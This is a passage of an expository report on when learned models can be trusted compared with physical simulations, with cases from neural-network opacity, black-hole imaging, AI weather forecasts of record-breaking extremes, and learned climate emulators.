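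## Which grounds of trust a learned model can inherit

Physicists trust a code because of what they can check about it. What they can check differs between a collider and a simulated universe, and also between a simulation and a learned model.

| Ground | In a simulation | In a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution checks | Comparison with the equations the program should solve | Usually no such equations, unless the model imitates a known calculation |
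| Observations | Often few that bear on the intended use | Often many test cases, as long as the use resembles them |
| Theory | Equations that scientists accepted beforehand | None by default, though developers can build some in |
| Proven techniques | Numerical methods with a record | Training methods with a record, which says less about any one model |
| Traceable parts | Parts that stand for known processes, though they are entangled | Parts that people designed, but seldom what training put into them |
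| Independent agreement | Weakened by shared code and ideas | Weakened by shared training data as well |

### Why a network's opacity is different

Suppose a small neural network has learned to predict temperatures in the heated rod. The correct rule adds half of a point's own temperature T to a quarter of each neighbour's. On the way to its answer, the network might compute two other numbers:

p = left neighbour + 3T

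q = right neighbour − T

It then adds a quarter of p to a quarter of q, which gives exactly the right result. If the point is at 100 degrees and its neighbours are at 0, p is 300, q is −100 and the new temperature is 50, although nothing in the rod is at 300 degrees. Countless other pairs of numbers would work as well, and a second network trained on the same data might well learn a different pair.

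The rod simulation can be stopped halfway to read off the temperature at every point, but stopping the network gives only two numbers, p and q, which don't stand for anything in particular. Humphreys's term "representational opacity" fits this case, because nobody knows what the network's internal representations mean. With two numbers, a little algebra recovers the law of heat conduction, but large networks have far too many numbers for this to work.

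Florian Boge divides the problem in two, as Doboszewski and Elder explain. People may not know how a network learns, and they may not know what it has learned. For the rod, the first problem would be not knowing why training arrived at p and q. The second would be not knowing whether the finished rule is the law of heat conduction or something that merely works for this rod.

The second kind of ignorance seems worse for trust. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that cosmologists trained on simulated galaxies. It could use a single galaxy to estimate the amount of matter in the universe to within about 10 per cent. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Each model had evidently learned something that held in only one family, and nobody could easily find out what. Climate modellers often cannot explain their models'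 successes either, but they know which physical laws they put in.

### Checks against equations and observations

Verification mostly has no equivalent for learned models. Programmers can check that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but there is usually no equation the finished model is supposed to solve. They also have no grid to refine. They can train a larger network and see whether its answers change, but without a known order of accuracy, they can't predict how quickly the errors should shrink.

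The exception is a network that does a familiar calculation faster. Doboszewski and Elder discuss α-DPI, a method that estimates features of a black hole's image, such as the diameter of its bright ring. A network proposes many possible values, and an ordinary calculation then weights each one by how well it fits the telescope data. This calculation gives bad values little weight, but it cannot recover a good value that the network never proposed, so it is only a partial check.

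Observations are the strongest ground for trusting a learned model. Training is tuning on an enormous scale, so a good fit to the training data shows very little, as it did for the model with a thousand settings. Developers therefore hold back some data and test the finished model on it.

Symons and Horner's argument about branching programs would count against networks too, because many of them contain units that work like switches, passing on a positive number but replacing a negative one with zero. One can again reply that a tester who knows the right answers can estimate the error rate from random inputs. Developers of learned models are often better placed to do this than climate modellers, because they needed a large supply of right answers to train the model.

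The estimate holds only for inputs like those in the test. In a well-known case, a network meant to tell huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow. Suppose 95 per cent of the wolf pictures and 5 per cent of the husky pictures show snow. A network that detects only snow will be right 95 per cent of the time, including on pictures that its developers held back from training, but it will classify every husky in snow as a wolf. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would only give a more precise estimate of its 95 per cent accuracy.

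### Putting theory and traceable parts into a network

The laws of motion still hold in a warmer world, so they can still support a climate model's predictions there. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background has no comparable support when it is shown a husky in winter. Training a network doesn't require a theory of its subject, so the network contains one only if its developers build it in or training happens to find it.

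O'Loughlin and colleagues want networks to allow more component-level understanding, the ability to say which part of a model caused a success or failure. They distinguish this from instrumental understanding, which is knowing how well a model does on a test, and statistical understanding, which is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs.

Most methods for explaining networks provide statistical understanding. For the rod network, one could raise T by a degree and see the prediction rise by half a degree, which is useful but would not reveal p and q. O'Loughlin and colleagues give an example from downscaling, in which researchers found that a network predicted North American surface temperatures mainly from air temperatures at several heights. This is somewhat reassuring because it is physically plausible.

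Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same network. In one survey cited by O'Loughlin and colleagues, 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers also asked people online how they resolved these disagreements. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

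O'Loughlin and colleagues therefore prefer to build some of the understanding into the model. In one of their examples, Tom Beucler and colleagues trained networks to imitate how rising moist air behaves in a detailed simulation. One network had no physical constraints. Another was penalized during training when it broke the conservation of energy or water. A third had extra layers that made breaking these laws impossible.

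Such a layer can calculate one term in a budget by subtraction after the network predicts the others. If 100 units of energy arrive and the network predicts that 60 go one way and 25 another, the layer assigns the remaining 15 to the third term.

The unconstrained network made the smallest errors in the climate it was trained on, but the other two networks did better in a climate 4 degrees warmer. Beucler's group measured violations of the conservation laws in squared units. The unconstrained network scored 458 in the training climate and about 300,000 in the warmer one. These scores correspond roughly to imbalances of 21 and 550 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide causes an imbalance of about 4. The network with the extra layers scored about two billionths or less in both climates.

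This substitutes for some of the theory in a simulation and provides a check that needs no observations, like the constant quantities that exposed the fault in simulated dark matter haloes. But a budget can balance and still be wrong. If the true shares were 60, 20 and 20 and the network got one wrong by 5, the layer would offset that with an equal and opposite error in another. Conservation laws also do little to determine where clouds form, which is the main uncertainty in climate models.

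Another example is a weather forecasting network whose forecasts became unstable in less than ten days. Its developers traced the instability to the Fourier transform, a mathematical step that breaks a map into waves. The transform treats the top edge of the map as joined to the bottom edge, as if someone who walked over the North Pole would arrive at the South Pole. When the developers replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, the forecasts stayed stable for up to a year.

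In both examples, people understood a part because they had designed it, but they still did not know what training had put into the weights. In the remaining example, David Bau and colleagues went further by identifying groups of units that produced trees or doors in a network that generates pictures. When they switched off the units for trees, the trees disappeared and the rest of the picture stayed much the same. Climate scientists did something similar when they replaced a model's cloud effects with observed ones and saw the simulated ocean carry heat in the right direction.

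A tree is easy to recognise, though, and nobody has a list of what a weather network's units should represent. Climate modellers start with such a list, which helped them with CESM2, the American model that simulated far too cold an ice age. When scientists put back an older scheme for cloud particles, the model behaved as expected, and they then found that the newer version had the wrong particle concentrations. A network that learned about clouds, rain and wind together has no separate cloud scheme to replace. Even climate models can be understood this way only to a limited extent, and the limits are probably much tighter for a network.

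### Computational reliabilism

If people can seldom see what a network has learned, they may have to judge it from outside. Computational reliabilism is the view that they can. Durán and Formanek developed it for simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs most of the time. (Durán counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand.) Besides having a good record, the algorithm must be likely to do well in an appropriate range of further cases.

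Durán sorts the signs of reliability into three types. Technical signs include validation, low error rates and the use of methods that have succeeded before. Scientific signs include whether experts have built accepted concepts and theories into the algorithm. Social signs include debate, replication and testing by other researchers. Most of the grounds for trusting simulations are on this list, so computational reliabilism is more a way of combining existing grounds than a new one. Durán leaves open how to weigh the grounds when they conflict.

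Durán uses a notorious network from 2016 to explain why technical performance is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. Durán takes its score of 0.954 on a standard measure to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but the measure is strictly the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which showed that it could not find a pattern in just any set of labels.

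It did not show what the pattern was, or that it had anything to do with crime. The network used no theory of why people commit crimes, and a conviction also depends on the laws and the courts. Durán concludes that the outputs were unjustified however accurate they were. He thinks that inspecting the network would not have helped, since learning which facial features produced a label does not justify believing the label. He is right about justification, but inspecting the network might well have exposed the fault sooner, as it did with the snow.

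Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists warned that the drug might leave some patients vulnerable to other viruses, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. Durán thinks this debate helped make the output credible. The case also shows that a learned model needs much less trust when it only makes suggestions that others will test before anyone relies on them.

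Past success with a technique is a weaker reason to trust a learned model than it was to trust a simulation. A numerical method for shocks works much the same way in each new program, but the result of a training method also depends on the data. The same method could produce a good classifier from one set of photographs and, from another, a classifier that only detects snow. Durán notes that even the settings that work best for one algorithm often do not suit another. A finished system may also become unreliable when it is used somewhere new. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

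### Rare errors and unknown failures

Humphreys came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk, he argued that the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record mistakenly places an innocent person at the scene of a crime, its error rate barely changes, but Humphreys held that people should no longer regard the program as reliable.

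Testing gives little protection against such errors. To be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than one in a million uses, a tester would need to run about three million test cases without finding one of these errors.

Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that a serious error need not always end trust. Users can first run the algorithm again under the same conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck. If it does recur, the remedy depends on what was wrong with their reasons for trust. A program that is reliable for bare faces may fail on masked ones, and users should then suspend their trust until people take off the masks or someone improves the program. If users relied on the wrong sign of reliability, as Wu and Zhang did, they must replace it with a better one.

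Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant sign of error. The NarxCare system, for example, wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes that doctors and other researchers examine such outputs and overrule them where necessary, which would let them keep trusting the system in other cases. He admits that his conditions will probably not cover every serious error.

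These rules are sensible, but they mostly apply after someone has noticed an error and worked out its cause. Rerunning a finished network is usually uninformative because it normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all its errors will recur, including harmless ones. To suspend their trust before an innocent person is arrested, users must also know that masks are a problem.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, lists three challenges to the view: opacity about errors, whether the merits of the methods and people behind a system carry over to its results, and whether anyone can judge a device's reliability without considering what is inside it. A mercury thermometer suggests that the last challenge is serious. A nurse can trust one because it has always been right about her patients, but only someone who knows it contains mercury can predict that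 it will stop working at about −39 °C, when mercury freezes. External evidence can be enough for the conditions in which people have tested a device, but predicting where else it will work usually requires knowing how it can fail.

The user of a learned model need not have evidence about the system itself, but, as with simulations, someone in the chain of people they rely on must. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that any assessment of reliability must consider the people involved and the ethical stakes. They add that if computational reliabilism is to guide action, the person who acts needs reasons of her own, and that this typically requires institutions to divide the work. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic network might have good reason to trust the regulator that examined it.

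### Agreement, and pictures of black holes

Learned models can agree because they share training data, even when they are wrong. Ten networks trained on the same family of simulated galaxies would probably give similar estimates of how much matter the universe contains, but all fail when tested on another family. Different designs would not make them independent if they all learned from the same data.

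Doboszewski and Elder use the Event Horizon Telescope to examine when agreement and other outside checks are enough for trust. The telescope is a worldwide group of radio telescopes that together act like one the size of the Earth. It produced the first image of a black hole, at the centre of the galaxy M87, and later one of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The telescopes capture only scattered pieces of the information needed for an image, so many images fit the data. Imaging programs fill the gaps with general assumptions, for example that brightness varies smoothly. The scientists ran several programs with many settings. They trusted the ring that appeared in most of the results, but not its bright spots, which moved from one result to another.

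The Event Horizon Telescope team has reason to want faster methods. It published an image from its 2017 data in 2019, but one from its 2018 data only in 2024, and planned new telescopes will collect far more data. Doboszewski and Elder think that opaque learned methods could help, and they cite a similar success in a search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope pictures. In that search, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained a network on the volunteers' answers, and it reported 2,487 more trails in the full archive. The researchers checked these themselves and confirmed 1,701.

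Almost a third of the reported trails therefore went unconfirmed, which would be a poor result if anyone had relied on the network alone. It did little harm because people checked the reported trails and could recognise real ones by eye. Their checks could not reveal trails the network had missed, but that hardly matters if the goal is only to find more asteroids.

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such methods:

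1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Scientists keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test and use the method where other methods have already given reliable results.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

Doboszewski and Elder consider the first three conditions sufficient for watching the same black holes at the same resolution as before. To learn something new, such as finer detail, scientists also need the fourth. When the conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method explainable.

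This seems right for repeated tasks, and it conflicts less than expected with O'Loughlin and colleagues' demand for traceable parts. Doboszewski and Elder accept that if the asteroid network had kept making mistakes, its opacity could have made the cause hard to find. Their conditions also require other methods that scientists already trust. A learned model that meets the third condition mostly saves time, while a model that goes further depends on agreement that may be hard to obtain.

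The PRIMO method shows how hard it can be to confirm a learned model's output independently. Lia Medeiros and colleagues used it to produce an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original, from the same 2017 data. PRIMO learned from about 30,000 simulated images how coarse and fine features go together, and used this to fill in the missing detail. Its developers made the simulated images using a black hole mass that came partly from the original image, so it is not independent confirmation if PRIMO's ring has the size expected for that mass.

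A version trained on random blobs could also reconstruct simulated black holes, though less efficiently, so the training pictures alone do not determine the result. But no other method can yet confirm the finer details, and Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on them. Medeiros's group also published a version of the image blurred to the telescope's resolution.

PRIMO does not use a neural network, and people can follow its method fairly well. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations it learned from, which compute how hot, magnetised gas moves around a black hole. For M87, a clear group of these simulations matches what astronomers see. For Sagittarius A*, the Event Horizon Telescope scientists compared the simulations with eleven observed facts, such as its size and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Two matched the nine facts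 that do not concern variability in every version of the calculation. Six simulations with less usual assumptions passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists ran it for longer.

The scientists could not tell whether the simulations left out some physics, one of the observations was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault, so they did not know what to change. Winsberg described this kind of opacity in climate models. If someone trained a network on these simulations and used it to interpret Sagittarius A*, making the network transparent would not solve the problem, because the errors could already be in its training data.

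## Learned weather and climate models as a test of the lessons

Learned weather models also get their training data partly from a simulation. Instruments never measure the whole atmosphere at once, so weather centres reconstruct past weather by running a physical forecasting model for a few hours, correcting it with observations from that period, and repeating this until they have covered decades. Meteorologists call the resulting series of complete maps a reanalysis. Most learned models use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

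To train a forecasting network, developers give it the maps for one moment and have it predict the maps for, say, six hours later. An algorithm compares the prediction with the reanalysis, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and does the same for other moments across several decades of data. The trained network can forecast ten days ahead in forty steps, each starting from the output of the one before.

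Such a network depends on the equations of motion even though it doesn't contain them. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026) points out that most learned models blend data science with physics indirectly, through their training data. Beucler and colleagues add that physical models supply the starting maps for most learned forecasts. A learned model therefore gets some indirect support from theory, along with the physical model's errors. For example, ERA5 makes the strongest tropical cyclones too weak, and models trained on it tend to do the same.

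The best reason to trust these models is that people can check their forecasts every day. A centre that issues two forecasts a day gets more than 700 checks a year for each location. Results from neighbouring days and places are not independent, but they still provide far more evidence than anyone will have about a projection for 2100, which can be checked only once. Learned models now rival physical ones for forecasts up to about a month ahead, according to Beucler and colleagues. However, that record applies only to particular models and tasks. In one benchmark, models built for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse after about ten days than a forecast of the usual conditions for the season.

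### Record-breaking weather

Warnings matter most in extreme weather, but most of the daily record is ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on conditions absent from the models' training data. For each place and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values that broke these records. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately.

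Zhang's team compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physical forecast. The learned models mostly had smaller errors over all the weather of 2020, but HRES forecast record-breaking events better at almost every range, especially in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The team found the same pattern in the weather of 2018 and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

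The team also found that the learned models' forecasts of records were correlated, and suggested that shared training data might have given the models shared errors. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because models that forecast records well would also agree.

A more serious difficulty is that these learned models are deterministic, so each gives a single forecast, and training pushes that forecast towards an average. Suppose that on a certain kind of summer day a town has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 36 degrees and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 41, and that its record is 39. The mean, 37 degrees, has the smallest average squared error, so a model trained to minimise that error will never forecast a record on such a day. A run of a physical model instead follows one possible future. If it follows the hot one as often as the real weather does, it will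 forecast 41 degrees on one such day in five.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that Zhang's comparison therefore confuses the type of forecast with its quality. They are right that averaging explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but it cannot by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. On the town's record days, the average forecast is always 4 degrees too low. A physical run with no extra information is exactly right on a fifth of those days and 5 degrees too low on the rest, so its root mean square error is larger, at about 4.5 degrees. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about those days, a tendency to exaggerate extremes, or a more favourable set of reference data.

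### Comparing ensembles

Wessel's team avoided the problem of averages by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability that it will be broken is 30 per cent. The team scored these probabilities by the squared difference from what happened, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0. The penalty for a 30 per cent forecast is 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Unlike a test on record days alone, this score penalises false alarms as well as misses.

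In a test on heat over land in 2022, two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, scored 24 and 21 per cent better than ECMWF's physical ensemble at forecasting record heat three days ahead. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble. For the learned ensembles, the figure was between 9 and 21 per cent.

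Much of the difference in missed records arises because the physical ensemble's forecasts of surface temperature are too similar to one another, a known fault. After a standard statistical correction, the ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records. But its score for record heat improved by only 14 per cent, which left the learned ensembles ahead.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles against the physical one on heat, cold and wind. They measured how far each new value exceeded the old record, in units of the typical year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physical one at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two units beyond it.

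| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of forecast | Single forecasts | Ensembles | Ensembles |
| Test years | 2018 and 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Records tested | Heat, cold, wind | Heat | Heat, cold, wind |
| Better forecasts | Physical | Learned | Mostly learned for heat and cold, mixed for wind |

The growing advantage on extreme heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases in the year were two units beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than the physical ensemble's. It scored better overall because it gave fewer false alarms, while the physical ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but a different one from forecasting an unprecedented heatwave.

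The choice of reference data also affects which forecasts score best. ERA5 and the maps from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts are both reconstructions, and they disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's starting maps, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles clearly did better when scored against the starting maps, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. The team therefore scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles did better there too, by 7 to 10 per cent on records three days ahead. This is probably the best evidence for them, because neither ensemble was trained directly on the station readings.

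Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's starting maps. Zhang's main comparison used each model's own reference, and its check with a common reference used the starting maps. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The case for the physical model is therefore strongest for wind, although a forecast that exaggerates strong winds would also do well on this measure.

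Further work on single forecasts suggests that the learned models contain more information about extremes than their mild forecasts show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way and found that GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the physical and learned models contain similar information and that their rankings depend mostly on how a score treats misses and false alarms. But the first paper recalibrated the forecasts with the same data it used to test them, so a forecaster could not count on the same improvement next year.

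Zhang's results are a good reason not to base warnings on the raw output of those deterministic models alone, but they do not establish that learned models in general cannot forecast records. In the ensemble studies, some learned systems gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than a leading physical system did, though this does not show that they can forecast weather unlike any in their training data. Zhang's team is now testing ensembles too, according to Physics World.

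### Stronger storms than any in training

Weather that breaks records in one place may be common in another. London had never recorded 40°C before July 2022, but the training data for a global model included many such days from hotter places. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

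Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a harder kind of extrapolation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. They retrained a learned model without the strong cyclones in its training data, then tested it on the strongest storms. It could not forecast them accurately from what it had learned about weaker ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model showed some skill at forecasting strong cyclones there, so something it had learned from other oceans carried over.

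This design answers a question that the studies of local records leave open, because the researchers knew exactly what was missing from the training data. It covers one model and one kind of storm, so it cannot show that every learned model would fail. But it suggests checking whether the training data contain similar weather anywhere, as well as whether the event broke a local record.

### A missing butterfly

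Even a learned model with an excellent forecasting record may behave unlike the atmosphere. According to physical models, small disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly, and the smallest grow fastest at first. This "butterfly effect" limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, because halving an already tiny error in the starting conditions adds almost no time to the useful forecast.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the learned models they examined lacked this rapid growth. Disturbances still grew, but slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it remained skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the equivalent forecasting network.

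Backward forecasts should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states. For example, running the heated rod's five-point rule backwards multiplies a zigzag error by almost seven at every step, so an error of a hundredth of a degree in the middle of the rod would grow to more than 100 degrees after five steps.

The researchers trace all this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on equations that couple a few slow quantities to many fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow quantities, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on everything, at short intervals, behaved much more like the equations, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with daily steps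 was skilful for 9.3 days, while the one with hourly steps was skilful for only 2.0 days, though its errors grew at a faster, more realistic rate.

The learned models may therefore forecast well partly because they leave out something real. Artificial viscosity also improves a simulation by misrepresenting the fluid, but modellers can use conservation laws to show which results it does not affect. Nobody has yet given a comparable argument for leaving out the butterfly effect. A model's good forecasts are enough reason to trust its forecasts, but not its simulations of how the atmosphere would respond to a disturbance or to a change in the climate.

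### How learned models respond to a warmer ocean

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gives learned models tests that climate scientists designed for physical ones. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results, for eight models from six groups. Developers trained their models on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then used them to simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period, although one model had been trained on the first year and a half of it.

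Most of the learned models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4, an American physical model, did. The comparison favored the learned models, because they had trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not been tuned to it. They also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño, the occasional warming of the tropical Pacific. But several underestimated the warming of recent decades, and some did so even for years in their training data.

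The organisers also asked what would happen if the whole sea surface were 2 or 4 degrees warmer. Nobody knows the exact answer, but physics and physical models suggest that the air should warm about as much as the sea and that land should warm more. Two of the models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, gave roughly this result. Two others warmed but left out the extra warming over land. The remaining three of the seven in the main comparison warmed too little over the ocean and implausibly cooled over land. (The eighth was a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

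Some of these failures may come from how developers prepared the data. Sea surface temperature has no value on land, so several teams filled the gaps with a constant and did not raise that constant in the warming test. Their networks then received a combination of warmer sea and unchanged land values that was absent from the training data. But this does not fully explain the results, since one of the models that cooled over land had not used such a constant.

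### Separating causes that rose together

AIMIP did not allow models to use carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could use it as a clock to learn when particular El Niños happened, or as a shortcut to the warming trend. The hypothetical rules below, for the warming of air over land, show why such a shortcut cannot be detected from the historical record. Temperatures are in degrees and carbon dioxide is in parts per million.

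| Learned rule for warming | Past: sea +0.5, carbon dioxide +60 | Sea +4, carbon dioxide unchanged | Sea unchanged, carbon dioxide +60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × sea warming | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.01 × rise in carbon dioxide | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 × sea warming + 0.005 × rise in carbon dioxide | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

All three rules fit the past perfectly. They differ only when the sea and the carbon dioxide change separately, which hardly ever happens in the record.

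A version of ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, reproduced past warming when it received carbon dioxide as an input. The AIMIP version did not receive it and failed to capture the trend. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) concludes that the versions with carbon dioxide appear to have relied on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. The earlier success was therefore poor evidence that the model had learned how a warming sea heats the air. Physical models with the wrong climate sensitivity can also match past warming if their aerosols offset the error.

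*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) tested ACE2 in more detail by warming one patch of sea at a time in the model and recording how the energy leaving the planet changed. The resulting map agreed with what physicists expect, but using it to reconstruct the effect of the sea's actual warming did not produce the expected trend. The model had apparently learned some of the right local relationships but not their combined effect.

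Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for using learned models in climate science:

1. Influences such as greenhouse gases must enter the model explicitly enough for scientists to change each one separately.
2. Scientists must test the model under conditions outside its training data, including extremes and climates that never happened.

These requirements would rule out a model that represents carbon dioxide only through its correlation with other variables. They are minimum requirements, and a model could meet both and still simulate clouds incorrectly.

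### Matching a simulator

A network can be trained on conditions that never happened by using data from a physical simulation instead of a reanalysis. The resulting emulator is like the statistical ones that modellers use for tuning, except that it produces weather step by step. An early version of ACE could simulate about 800 years in a day on one graphics processor, so scientists could do many more runs than with a physical model.

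Beucler and colleagues describe several versions of ACE, an emulator trained on the American atmosphere model SHiELD. One version was trained on climates with carbon dioxide at today's level, twice that level and four times that level. It correctly reproduced SHiELD's climate at three times today's level, including the heaviest rainfall. But when the researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the emulated atmosphere reached its final, much warmer state in about 90 days. SHiELD's took far longer because the ocean had to warm first. The emulator had learned what each settled climate looks like, and it failed to conserve energy during the transition.

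The developers then added training simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. The new version did much better in the sudden-change test and in one that held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level while the sea warmed. It needed about a quarter fewer training samples than either of the versions it improved on, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount.

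Nobody could have made this improvement with observations alone, since no such experiments have been run on the real Earth. But Beucler and colleagues stress that agreement with a held-out simulation shows how well a model matches the simulator, not how well it matches the Earth. A perfect emulator of HadCM3 would give 0.44 metres of sea-level rise because HadCM3 does, and applying that figure to the real sea would still require all the evidence that HadCM3 needed. An emulator of CESM2 would also reproduce CESM2's implausibly cold ice age. A thousand emulated runs can show how much the results vary by chance within one model's climate, but they add no independent support for that model.

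### Learned clouds inside physical models

Another approach keeps the physical equations for large-scale winds and uses a network only for processes such as clouds. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh criticised this approach in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021). She argued that these networks, unlike the traditional parameterisations they replace, do not represent physical processes even crudely. She blamed this for their poor performance in climates unlike those in their training data, and concluded that they make a climate model's predictions less reliable.

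Her objection identifies a real loss, because a modeller can ask whether clouds in a warmer world would still form at 80 per cent average humidity, but usually cannot ask whether one of a network's weights would still hold. Developers have since restored some physics, for example with layers that enforce conservation of energy. In NeuralGCM, the network is trained together with the physical equations, so it learns from how its errors affect the wind as well as from the errors themselves. For ICON, a German model, developers used an algorithm to search for an equation that people can read.

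The AIMIP results only partly fit Kawamleh's explanation. NeuralGCM-HRD has a physical core and gave a plausible response to a warmer sea, as she would expect. But DLESyM, which has no such core, also gave a plausible temperature response. With so few models, and only one physical model for comparison, nobody can say how much the physics contributed. Results from the ACE emulators also suggest that some of the failures she described came from training on too narrow a range of climates. Training on a wider range does not fully answer her objection, though, because the data for warmer climates have to come from simulations that contain parameterisations of their own.

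In *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization*, Jebeile, Lam and colleagues (2023) examined whether letting an algorithm learn cloud formulas from data is more objective than having modellers choose and tune them partly by judgement. They argued that machine learning can improve the formulas but still requires expert judgement, much as ordinary tuning does, because somebody has to choose the data, the design of the network and the measure of error.

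Later experience supports these lessons. During the training of ACE2, the version with the smallest short-range errors was not always the one with the best long-term climate, so its developers had to decide which mattered more. ICON's learned formula improved the model only if the developers also recalibrated the existing formulas around it. Lenhard and Winsberg described this entanglement in ordinary climate models, and learning one part from data does not remove it.

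How far to trust a learned part of a model probably depends on the process it represents. Beucler and colleagues think it plausible that snow today, from the edge of the tropics to the poles and from valleys to mountain tops, already occurs in the conditions it will meet in a warmer world. CliMA, the partly learned model tested on weekly forecasts, therefore learns how snow behaves from observations, within equations that conserve water and energy. Clouds are harder because they respond both to warming and directly to the carbon dioxide that causes it, and temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together. CliMA calculates the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation from physics and learns only smaller-scale processes, such as how clouds mix with the air around them. Its developers still have to show that what it learns about this mixing will hold in a warmer climate.

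## Whether the lessons extend to language models

A language model is a learned model trained to predict the next piece of a text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. People use the same model for thousands of purposes, most of which have no single target system, so the comparison with simulation is looser than for a weather network. The studies discussed here are about language models, and the links to simulation are this report's inferences from the earlier cases.

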